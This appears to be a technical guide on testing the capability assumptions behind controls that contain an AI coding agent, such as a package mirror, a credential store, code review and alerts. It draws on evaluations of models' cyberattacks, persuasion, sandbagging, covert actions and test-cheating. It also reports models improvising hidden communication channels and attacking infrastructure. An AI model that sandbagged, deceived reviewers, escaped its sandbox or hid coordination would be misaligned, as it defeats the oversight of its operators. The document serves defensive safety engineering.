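| 7. Result | The number of successes in a stated number of runs |
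| 8. Inference back to the control | If the success rate could be high enough to matter over all the agent's runs, S5 cannot rely on this assumption |

Tokens are the word fragments a language model reads and writes, and their number roughly measures how much work it does. Entry 5 allows the model unlimited time and copies, which no test can match, so the company has to choose a budget for each run and then count the runs.

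The task in step 5 is awkward to build because nobody knows the answer in advance, so an expert has to check each flaw the model reports. A substitute that takes less expert work is to test the model, without internet access, on an older version of the software with a flaw that became public after the model's training data ended.

The assumption in entry 5 is only that the model cannot find a flaw, so failing a test of finding flaws is enough to support it. A model that passes separate tests of finding and exploiting flaws may still be unable to do one after the other. Models often do well on single tasks but fail to put them in sequence, so Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* uses attack trees to build longer scenarios.

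Evaluation settings can change the result a great deal. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave up to 12 models much larger token budgets than published tests usually allow, and repeated chances to submit an answer. Scores rose substantially in several fields, including cybersecurity, and newer models reached higher scores at large budgets. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that each tenfold increase in computing budget brought roughly the same extra progress, and that performance did not level off. A claim that a model cannot do something is therefore incomplete unless it states the budget.

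Extra copies of the agent are harder to imitate in an evaluation. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget among separate attempts helped least on tasks in environments that keep their state, which include most cyber tasks. But those attempts shared nothing, whereas copies of the example agent can read one another's notes. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one model built on the progress a different model had made on the same target, which saved time and money.

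### Why "cyber capability" is too broad

Two tests of the same pair of OpenAI models differ on whether cyber capability has improved. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-6 Astra broke into a well-protected simulated network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports almost equal scores for evasion (avoiding detection), with 52% for GPT-6 Astra and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. S2 and S5 depend on something like the first ability and S6 on something like the second, so a register entry that mentions only "cyber capability" could be updated in the wrong direction for at least one of the three.

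A usable name is one that lets two evaluators agree on whether a given run succeeded. "Finds an unknown flaw in a package server within 100 million tokens" passes that test. Goemans and colleagues also provide a scale for the level, since their suite for finding flaws has three grades of difficulty:

- a known flaw, with a short description of it to go on;
- a flaw that existing scanning tools can find;
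- a complex new flaw that such tools miss.

S5 depends on the third grade as long as the company keeps its mirror up to date. Almost all current models would pass the first.

A name can also be too narrow. A test of the company's own mirror, with its exact version and settings, would give the most relevant evidence, but it would need repeating after every update, and no outside organisation would have published it. Naming the kind of product is a reasonable compromise, as long as the test covers several products of that kind.

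### The arithmetic of zero successes

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as simply true or false, and acknowledge that probabilities might be more accurate. Repeated runs supply some. A model with a true success rate of p fails n independent runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability has dropped to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Beyond about 30 runs, 3/n is close enough.

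| Runs, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Expected successes in 1,000 deployed runs, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 259 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

The last column shows what the evidence fails to rule out. It is not a forecast, because the true rate may be zero. A company that starts 200 runs every working day does 1,000 a week, so even 300 straight failures to escape are compatible with about ten escapes a week.

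The usual objective is that the agent never gets out, which is much harder to support. To be 95% confident that the chance of even one escape in 1,000 runs is at most 5%, testers would need about 58,000 runs in which the agent fails every time. At $168 per run, the median for the newer Astra model on AISI's hardest network, this would cost nearly $10 million.

A company is unlikely to spend that much on a package mirror, but it can get a margin in less expensive ways. Testers can use a task that is clearly easier than the real one, since a model that fails the easier task 300 times probably has a much lower success rate on the real one. The company can also limit the number of runs, or add a second barrier that takes a different ability to get past.

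The formula covers only variation between runs of the same task. Three hundred failures against one package server are weak evidence about another, so 30 runs against each of ten servers would be more useful. The runs also have to test the model now in use, and it has to be trying to succeed.

### S5 and the 32-step network attack

AISI's best-known test of this kind is "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploration to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with 100 million tokens each. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*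 reports that a later checkpoint (a further-trained version of the same model) finished 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

Ten attempts leave a lot of uncertainty, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 and 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. These results alone do not establish that the later checkpoint was better, although it also completed a second simulation that the earlier one had failed to complete. The difference matters less to a defender than it seems, because an agent that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts.

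The test resembles S5 in that the model starts inside the network and has to move between machines and network segments. But AISI put the weaknesses there on purpose, so the result is evidence against the assumption that "the model cannot carry out a long attack across a weakly defended network", whereas entry 5 is about finding an unknown flaw in one piece of server software. The simulation also has no defenders or defensive software, and there is no penalty for setting off alerts.

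No published evaluation appears to cover package servers specifically. Irregular's test of GPT-6 Astra is closer. The model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. A company could use that result to defend entry 5 only if it could show that its package mirror is fully hardened, and most internal mirrors probably aren't.

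Some evaluators reached more reassuring conclusions. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), published in June, concluded that frontier AI systems were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers". An attacker would care about reliability, but unreliability is not enough for S5, which requires the model to fail practically every time.

One confirmed success within the agreed budget, against an up-to-date package server, would make entry 5 false. OpenAI's agents had already achieved one by the end of May, outside any planned test of that ability.

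### S2 and two tests of forbidden access

To defeat S2, the model has to use an ordinary account to reach data that the account is not allowed to read. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a test of almost exactly this. AISI's engineers tested several models on a staging copy of AISI's research platform, which had the same defences as the real one but no real data. Each agent started with an ordinary researcher's access and had to reach information that a researcher should not be able to read.

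One model managed it for less than £150 in tokens by combining five steps. AISI's engineers, who have since fixed the problem, could follow the route but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the agents' activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to assume credentials.

Access came through a misconfiguration, but entry 2 mentions only flaws in the store's software. A company that tested the entry as written could get a reassuring result and still lose its credentials through a mistake in its settings. The failure condition should therefore read "the agent gets past the permission check through a flaw or a misconfiguration".

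AISI's account of the exercise doesn't give the number of attempts, so it shows that a model can do this but not how often it succeeds. It also covers only one platform.

In Zero Energy, the well-protected network that GPT-6 Astra broke into, the goal was to recover a scrambled copy of an administrator's password, and AISI had not planted a route to it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs. By the same formula in reverse, the true success rates are probably above 78% and 76%, respectively. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

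Help Net Security also lists what the test left out. The network had automated protection on its machines but nobody watching or responding, and AISI had to turn off some of Windows' built-in defences. The network was small, had no cloud services or real users, and lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The models ran without their usual safeguards, which is the right setting for testing a capability assumption, because refusing to attack reflects a model's propensity rather than its capability.

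A mistake in the setup also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended. This makes the result weaker evidence about an outside attacker but more relevant to S2, because the example agent also starts inside the network. Unlike the models in the test, that agent has a working account.

Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results do not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. He is right, but entry 2 needs evidence that the model can't get the credentials, and neither test provides any. The company should mark the assumption as contradicted for models of this strength, unless it identifies a protection that both test systems lacked.

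### S3 and the persuasion study

An engineer might approve a harmful change because it is well disguised or because the agent's explanation is convincing. The second case requires the capability to change a person's judgement through text, for which there is an unusually large published test.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The study came from AISI, the University of Oxford and other institutions. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and rated it again. The AI models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for them. In a separate experiment, a model increased charity donations, compared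 with a neutral conversation, by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, their advantage over coached debaters disappeared. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their feeling that the other side had made things up barely correlated (r = 0.05) with the share of inaccurate claims in the conversation.

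Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. This fading does little to protect S3, because an engineer usually approves a change within minutes of reading the explanation.

The study is still indirect evidence about code review. The participants were online volunteers talking to strangers about politics or a donation of up to £1, and they had nothing in front of them to check, whereas an engineer has the code. None of the experiments involved reviewers, so the study is evidence against "the model cannot out-argue a skilled person by text" but doesn't show whether engineers believe false explanations of code they can read. It does suggest that limiting the agent's explanation to about 50 words would be an easy precaution, though nobody seems to have tested whether this improves reviews.

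The direct evidence for entry 3 is the company's own exercise. One miss in 20 planted changes is not enough to support the entry, which allows one in ten, because the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 22%. The company would need 29 planted changes with no misses, or 46 with at most one. Out of 46, nine or more misses would count against the assumption, and two to eight would leave it undecided. The company should set these numbers before the exercise, because afterwards somebody will be tempted to dismiss a miss as an unfair test.

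### How the inability argument has fared

AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* warns that confidence in the argument should fall as models' scores approach the danger thresholds. Doubts about whether the tests represent real abilities matter much more when a model nearly passes than when it fails badly.

In cybersecurity, models now score too high for the original version to work. No model could complete AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025, and a year later Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of them. In its next update, AISI reported that the model solved the six longest tasks in its suite every time, even with a budget of only 2.5 million tokens. A developer can hardly use tests like these to argue that a frontier model is incapable of cyberattacks. The template also focused on models helping human attackers and treated attacks by AI systems acting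 alone as speculative, but they no longer are.

The argument's structure has held up better than its conclusion. AISI expected arguments about stronger models to rely on safeguards, but expected most of them to still include some claim of inability. S5 does both, since it relies on the firewall and assumes the model can't get through the mirror. Such claims are much narrower than the original one. They are easier to state precisely but harder to find evidence for, because AISI and Irregular don't design their tests around one company's mirror.

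### Assumptions with no direct test

Several of the example design's assumptions concern capabilities that no published evaluation appears to test directly. Their entries should stay "unsupported", and each should note what result would count against the assumption.

| Assumption: the model cannot... | Nearest published evidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| disguise harmful code well enough to get past working engineers (S3) | None with a current model | Nine or more misses among 46 planted changes |
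| spread a harmful plan over several changes (S3) | None | Reviewers approve every part of a planted plan |
| talk an engineer into handing over a key (S2) | Hackenburg and colleagues, on opinions and donations | An engineer gives the agent a dummy key in an exercise |
| do harm while staying below the alert threshold (S6) | Irregular's evasion score; AISI's cloud exercise | The agent reaches a planted target and no alert fires |
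| follow one plan for more than 30 days across separate runs (S6) | None; the median GPT-6 Astra run on Zero Energy took under two days | The agent finishes such a plan using only its own notes |

The company could run most of these tests itself. The last one doesn't need to take a month, because the difficulty comes from the breaks between runs. If the agent normally does 60 runs in 30 days, testers can do 60 in quick succession and, after each one, clear everything except the branch.

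## When an evaluation result does not support the assumption

Suppose the company tests entry 5, and the model fails to find a usable flaw in a package server in all 300 runs. The network lead would like to replace "unsupported" with that result. By the earlier arithmetic, the result implies a success rate below about 1%, but only if the model tried its best, had everything it needed and worked under conditions at least as generous as those in the company's segment. If any of that is untrue, the entry is still unsupported, even if the count is accurate.

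### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do, through tools, prompting, training or computing budget. A run can fail for reasons that have little to do with ability. For example, the model may have lacked a tool, answered in the wrong format or run out of tokens partway through a promising approach. These failures lower the score, so weak elicitation makes a capability assumption look safer than it is.

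METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a fairly careful procedure. METR first uses a small set of development tasks to choose a scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and manages its work) and fix spurious failures. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. Keeping the two sets separate stops the testers from tuning their setup to the tasks whose results they report. Afterwards, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens, and several people review any runs that look like cheating. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

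The example company could do much of this on a smaller scale, starting by reading its failed runs. If 120 of the 300 stopped because a debugging tool did not start, only 180 count, and the upper bound on the success rate rises from 1.0% to 1.7%. If most runs hit the token limit while the model was still making progress, the test is weak evidence of what it could do with a larger budget. The company should also include a few tasks that the model ought to pass, such as exploiting a well-known flaw in an old package server. If the model fails those too, the setup is probably broken.

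Evaluators need some help that only the developer can provide. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the model's raw reasoning, a setup guide for its coding software and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer restrictions. An ordinary customer may get none of these, and could then mistake the model's refusal to do a task for an inability to do it.

### Models that recognise a test

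A model may work out that it is in a test and behave differently, or even fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published results from tests for covert actions, such as secretly withholding or distorting task-relevant information. The tests used more than 180 artificial environments that gave models a reason and an opportunity to act covertly. OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions 13% of the time and o4-mini 8.7%. After training meant to discourage this, the rates fell to 0.4% and 0.3%. In one environment, o3 read that its developer might not release a model that did too well at chemistry, and reasoned that it should get some questions wrong.

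The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less common. Part of the improvement may therefore come from models recognising tests. The percentages also come from two 2025 models in situations built to tempt them, so they are poor estimates of how often a current model would sandbag at a company like the one in the example.

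A model's awareness that it is being tested undermines tests of propensity more than tests of capability. If the model still does its best, the capability result is valid. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, but also detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold. A model that cheats to raise its score is probably not trying to lower it, at least on those tasks. It might behave differently if the test result would lead somebody to restrict it.

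METR says it could become more worried about future models if they showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they may have learned to avoid detection. It thinks traditional testing before release cannot determine whether this has happened, and that an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out.

The company can make the model less likely to recognize a test by running it in a copy of the company's real segment, with the company's own repositories and ordinary-looking tasks. It can also look for uneven results, such as a model that solves hard tasks but fails easier ones of the same kind. A developer can run a stronger check by training the model briefly on solved examples. If the score then rises much more than a few examples could explain, the model probably had the ability already.

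### Tests that run out of hard tasks

METR is best known for its time horizons. It times skilled people on software tasks, then fits a curve that predicts how likely a model is to complete a task of a given length. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. The method needs some tasks that the model fails, because otherwise the data doesn't show where its ability ends.

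Fewer of those tasks are still too hard for frontier models. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Claude Opus 4.6 came out the next month with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). On 8 May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the suite.

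METR has since added longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November update put GPT-6 Astra at about a working week. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still warns in its full title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

An estimate near a test's ceiling may mean little. For example, METR produced three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same runs, depending on how it treated the runs in which the model cheated.

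| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The lowest and highest are more than four and a half doublings apart. If horizons double every four months, the choice of scoring rule can change the result as much as a year and a half of progress would.

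For S5, the cheating is more informative than any of the estimates. In one case, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. METR's usual method counts that as a failure, which is reasonable for a measure of honest software work. But exploiting a flaw in the surrounding system is close to what S5 assumes the model won't manage with the mirror. A company that recorded only "11.3 hours" in its register would leave out this evidence.

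If a model scores near the top of an evaluation, the company should record the score in the register as a lower bound on the model's capability. A lower bound can be evidence against an assumption that the model cannot do something, but it cannot support that assumption. For support, the company needs harder tasks that the model demonstrably fails.

### Evidence of the wrong kind

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured a hundredfold drop in attacks on infrastructure when it switched from the lighter, generic prompts it uses to evaluate research models to the production software and system prompt of Codex, its coding product. A system prompt is the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request. OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary and reports a similar drop with ChatGPT's software and prompt.

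This finding is useful evidence about propensity, but it does not support entry 5, because changing the prompt makes the model less likely to attack the mirror without removing the skills it would use.

Suppose the agent attacks the infrastructure in 20% of runs under a generic prompt and in 0.2% under a better one. A company that starts 1,000 runs a week would still expect two attempts a week. If the model can get through the mirror, the better prompt won't keep it off the internet for long. An engineer could also weaken the prompt's effect by editing it, and an outsider might do so by planting instructions in a package description. The company should record the finding in a separate propensity entry, with the software and prompt as conditions. For entry 5, it needs to test the model with instructions to break out.

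Opinions are another weak substitute for a test. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that the report cited results from a staff survey about using the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of the sample size and the wording and coarseness of the questions. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls later that year that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, and METR treated this as very weak evidence. The example company would have a similar problem if it asked its engineers whether the agent could get through the mirror, since hardly any of them will have tried. Their opinions are more useful for choosing what to test.

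### Differences between the test and the deployment

A model's failure on a test is evidence that it can't do a task only if the test conditions were at least as favourable to the model as real use in every respect that matters. The company can check these conditions one by one. The figures here are invented.

| Condition | In the test | In use | Does a failure still count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | March | September | No |
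| Tools | Command line | Command line and a debugger | Only for flaws that a debugger would not help to find |
| Tokens per run | 100 million | 20 million | Yes |
| Copies | One | 40, with shared notes | No |
| Refusals | Off | On | Yes |

The model version causes the most trouble because published results lag behind releases. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from an early version. In early September, METR's page still had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, and METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. A company that cites a result for an older model related to its own should mark the evidence as indirect.

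The choice of tasks and budget can also hide behaviour. OpenAI found that its agents were more likely to join the improvised message board on the mirror when they had more room to reason. In ExploitGym, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A short test of solvable tasks would probably have revealed much less of this behaviour.

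Switching off a collaboration feature may not stop copies of an agent from communicating. During training, some of OpenAI's models learned to improvise communication channels when the official collaboration tool was unavailable. The company deploying the agent should therefore either test as many copies together as it runs, with the same shared branch, or stop the copies from reading one another's notes.

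### Setting a review date

Even a sound result stops being useful as models improve. If ability grows at a steady exponential rate, the time until it reaches the level that breaks a control is

time left = log₂(assumed limit ÷ current level) × doubling time

Suppose that S5 holds as long as the agent's 50% time horizon for finding flaws stays below eight hours, and that the horizon measured in tests is two hours. The horizon would reach the limit after two doublings, so the time left depends on how long a doubling takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found a doubling time of about seven months for software tasks since 2019. In January, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Several later estimates were close to four months, and Faisal gives 3.6 months for the November update.

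| Doubling time | Twofold margin | Fourfold margin | Sixteenfold margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 7.2 months | 14.4 months |
| 89 days | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |

The time runs from the date of the measurement, even if somebody writes the entry months later. The company also has to subtract the time it needs to act. If it tested on 1 March, expects the margin to last six months and needs two weeks to install a firewall, it has to do the review by mid-August.

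The easiest mistake is to set the limit at the wrong success rate. A 50% time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, but S5 requires the model to fail practically always. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads the chart as showing an 80% horizon of about 4 hours. If a curve of the type METR uses passes through 16 hours at 50% and 4 hours at 80%, the odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length. A task four times as long as the 50% horizon then has odds of one to four, or a 20% success rate. The rate falls to 1% only when the task is about 99 times as long as the 50% horizon.

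The eight-hour limit would therefore suit a flaw that takes a skilled person about 800 hours to find, if the company could tolerate success in 1% of runs. For a flaw that takes 32 hours, the limit would be about 20 minutes, and the agent in the example would have passed it long ago. These figures are rough because they extend the curve well beyond METR's data. They still show that a fourfold gap between a task's length and a model's 50% horizon does not provide a safety margin for a control like S5.

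One reason the trend may not hold is that an agent's ability jumps when a company installs a new model and changes little in between. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives an example from early 2026. Its author had expected the best 50% horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, then reached about 12 hours, up from about five. That is a doubling every two months, and that single release would have used up more than half of a fourfold margin. Entries 2, 3 and 5 therefore treat a new model as an early-review event.

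Progress may also be speeding up. An 11-week study by METR found that Anthropic's benchmark results had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. METR saw no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the next year. Infobae adds that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and that the benchmark index covers easily verified tasks and might exaggerate the improvement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

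A trend in software tasks may not apply to the ability in the register. In a January note, METR (2026) reported time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software and research tasks. The trend's starting level is also uncertain. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting errors in the human task times might lower frontier models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. If horizons double every four months, a 30% error moves a review date by about two months.

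Naam argues that benchmark trends greatly overstate how much models can do in real work and how fast that is growing. By his calculation, models succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, whereas extrapolating from benchmarks gives task lengths more than 30 times as long. He attributes the gap largely to real work being messier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) does report growth, with success on two-to-four-hour tasks rising from 23% in March to 46% in October. But success varied by kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models.

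Getting through a package mirror resembles a benchmark task more than a research project, because the agent finds out at once whether a connection works and can try again if it doesn't. For S5, the company should therefore plan with the faster doubling times, even though Naam may well be right about research. His figures may be a better guide to the assumptions behind S3 and S6, which involve a human reader or a plan lasting weeks.

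### Putting a number on confidence

A manager who has to approve the design may want a single figure for how likely the argument is to be right. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to produce one for a fragment of the cyber inability argument by Goemans and colleagues. They used Assurance 2.0, an existing method for building and assessing safety cases, and combined their confidence in seven parts of the argument. They did this both by multiplying the probabilities and by adding up the doubts, so that a part with 99% confidence contributes 1% of doubt. To reach 95% overall, either method needed about 99.3% confidence in every part:

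0.993⁷ ≈ 0.952

1 − (7 × 0.007) = 0.951

Barrett and colleagues expect such confidence to be very hard to reach, especially where a part depends on a judgement about the future. The eight-step trace for S5 has the same problem. If the steps were independent and the company were 95% sure of each, it could be only 66% sure of all eight.

Their result applies to an argument whose parts must all be true, and they suggest that several different lines of support for one claim might do better. An extra barrier can help in a similar way. If the company is 90% sure the model cannot find a flaw in the mirror, and 90% sure a firewall beyond it would hold, there is a 99% chance that at least one is true, provided the two are independent.

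The individual probabilities must also be estimated. Barrett and colleagues propose a version of the Delphi method in which a panel of language models, instead of human experts, gives estimates and revises them over several rounds. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but a panel can be consistently wrong, and models tend to share errors.

They conclude that credible numbers are difficult to obtain, but that producing them improves the argument by exposing doubts. They recommend bringing in outsiders to find flaws. They would prioritise doubts by how much each could damage the argument, how likely it is to be correct and how much work it would take to resolve. For a register like the example company's, "high", "medium" or "low" is probably precise enough, and the reason next to the rating will be more useful than a decimal.

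### When the support has lapsed

Support for an assumption lapses when its review date passes without a new test, when an early-review event occurs or when somebody finds that the old test had one of the faults above. Its evidence cell then goes back to "unsupported", and the company has to do at least one of the following:

- strengthen the control so that it no longer depends on the assumption, for example by adding a firewall beyond the mirror;
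- restrict the deployment until the old evidence covers it again, by returning to the tested model, removing a tool or running fewer copies;
- rewrite the claim so that it states only what the evidence supports.

Barrett and colleagues similarly distinguish between removing a doubt by changing the system and removing it by changing the safety case. They also note that a weaker claim can warrant more confidence than a strong one. For instance, "the agent never reaches the internet" could become "the agent reaches the internet in fewer than 1% of runs", which 300 valid failures would support.

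Rewriting the assumption takes the least work and is the easiest option to abuse, so someone other than the entry's owner should check whether the weaker claim is still enough to protect what the design is meant to protect. Here it isn't, because it still allows nearly ten escapes a week, and the company wrote S4 and S5 to prevent even one.

Restricting the deployment is usually the quickest option, so it should come first, while the company retests the model or builds a stronger safeguard. For entry 5, staff could disconnect the mirror from the internet and load new packages by hand for the two weeks it takes to install the firewall. Engineers would wait longer for packages, but the agent could no longer use a flaw in the mirror to reach the internet.

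## Capability assumptions shared by several controls

The firewall that the company wants to put beyond its mirror would also be software, so a model that can find an unknown flaw in the mirror may well find one in the firewall. If the same ability gets the agent past both, the company's confidence in the two barriers together should still be only 90%, not the calculated 99%.

Defence in depth means protecting something with several layers so that it stays safe when one fails. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes independence as "the resource that defence in depth spends". A register sorted by control doesn't show how independent a design's layers are.

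### Sorting the register by capability

The same capability can appear in several rows of the assumption register, under different owners and in slightly different words, so each owner sees only one control at risk. An inverted register lists each capability once, along with every control that fails if the model has it. The team can build one in three steps.

1. Collect the capabilities from the register and merge the ones that describe the same ability.
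2. Take each ability in turn and go through every control in the design, including those with configuration entries, asking whether it would still work.
3. For each harm that matters most, write down which controls are left.

For the example design, the first two steps give this table.

| If the model can... | Controls that fail directly | What else may fail |
|---|---|---|
| find and exploit unpublished flaws in system software | Credential store (S2), container (S4), mirror (S5) | The software that enforces approvals (S3) and stores logs (S6) |
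| persuade an engineer through text | Engineer's approval (S3) | Credential store, if an engineer hands over a key |
| disguise harmful code | Engineer's approval (S3) | Permission settings kept in a repository (S1); the ban on internet access (S4, S5), because released code runs outside the segment |
| do harm below the alert threshold | Alerts (S6) | |
| follow one plan across separate runs | 30-day logs (S6) | Review of one change at a time (S3) |

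The second step matters because entry 4 of the register doesn't name a capability. The company chose to rely on the host's network rules, so a search for "flaw" would find the store and the mirror but miss the container. The same step shows that S3 depends slightly on the first row. The program that refuses to merge unapproved changes has flaws too, and an agent that could exploit one could merge its changes without fooling an engineer.

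The table should also record the capability level at which each control fails, since a container may be harder to escape than a mirror is to break into. When several barriers take the same skill to get past, together they are only as strong as the hardest one, like the steps under an AND node. The weaker barriers still help if the hardest is badly set up.

Research on AI alignment offers a precedent for this kind of table. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them. One condition was extreme or sudden growth in AI capabilities, which their table shows defeating four of the techniques, with a fifth unclear. They reached these judgements by argument and call the analysis highly exploratory. Sorting security controls by the model ability that defeats them seems to be a new combination,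 with no published standard behind it.

### What a shared assumption does to the numbers

One of the worst outcomes for the example company is that the agent leaves its container, takes the deployment credentials and reaches the internet with them. This happens only if the container, the store and the mirror all fail. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the model is good enough at finding flaws to defeat all three. If it isn't, each control still has a 3% chance of failing, independently of the others, perhaps because of a mistake in its settings. These figures are illustrative.

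Each control then fails with probability

0.02 + (0.98 × 0.03) = 4.94%

A manager who receives this figure from three different owners might multiply them:

0.0494³ ≈ 0.012%

That is about one in 8,300. The true probability that all three fail is

0.02 + (0.98 × 0.03³) ≈ 2.0%

or one in 50, which is some 166 times higher. All three owners gave the manager a correct figure, and more careful estimates of each control would not have prevented the mistake.

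The same figures show which improvements are worth paying for.

| Change | Chance that every control fails |
|---|---|
| None | 2.003% |
| Halve each control's independent failure rate, to 1.5% | 2.000% |
| Add a fourth control that the same ability defeats | 2.000% |
| Halve the chance that the model has the ability, to 1% | 1.003% |
| Add a control that fails 20% of the time, for unrelated reasons | 0.401% |

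A control that fails one time in five helps far more here than a fourth good control of the same kind as the first three. Dung and Mai argue similarly that research should often favour techniques that fail in different ways from the others, even if those techniques are less reliable. In their example, ten techniques each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they are independent, but 10% if they always fail together.

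Sharing an assumption lowers the risk when one failure is enough to cause harm. If the failure of any one of the three controls would hurt the company, treating their failures as independent gives a 14.1% chance of harm, while the true figure is 10.6%. The company therefore needs to know whether the steps in its attack tree are joined by AND or OR before it considers which assumptions they share.

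The 2% also differs from an ordinary failure rate because it reflects uncertainty about the model. If the model has the ability, every copy of the agent has it, and all three controls stay weak until somebody changes the design or the model.

### Common causes in reactors and software

Reliability engineers call this problem common-cause failure. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on safety at the LHC particle accelerator, models two barriers much as the example does, with one probability that a shared cause defeats both and a separate probability for each barrier's other failures. When the separate probabilities are small, a shared cause can account for most of the risk even if it is fairly unlikely.

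Nuclear regulators have worked on this for decades. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes several ways to calculate it. The simplest is the beta factor model, which splits a component's total failure probability Q into two parts:

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

The first part covers failures of that component alone, and the second covers causes that make every similar component fail at once. In the example, β is 2 ÷ 4.94, so about 40% of each control's failures come from the shared ability.

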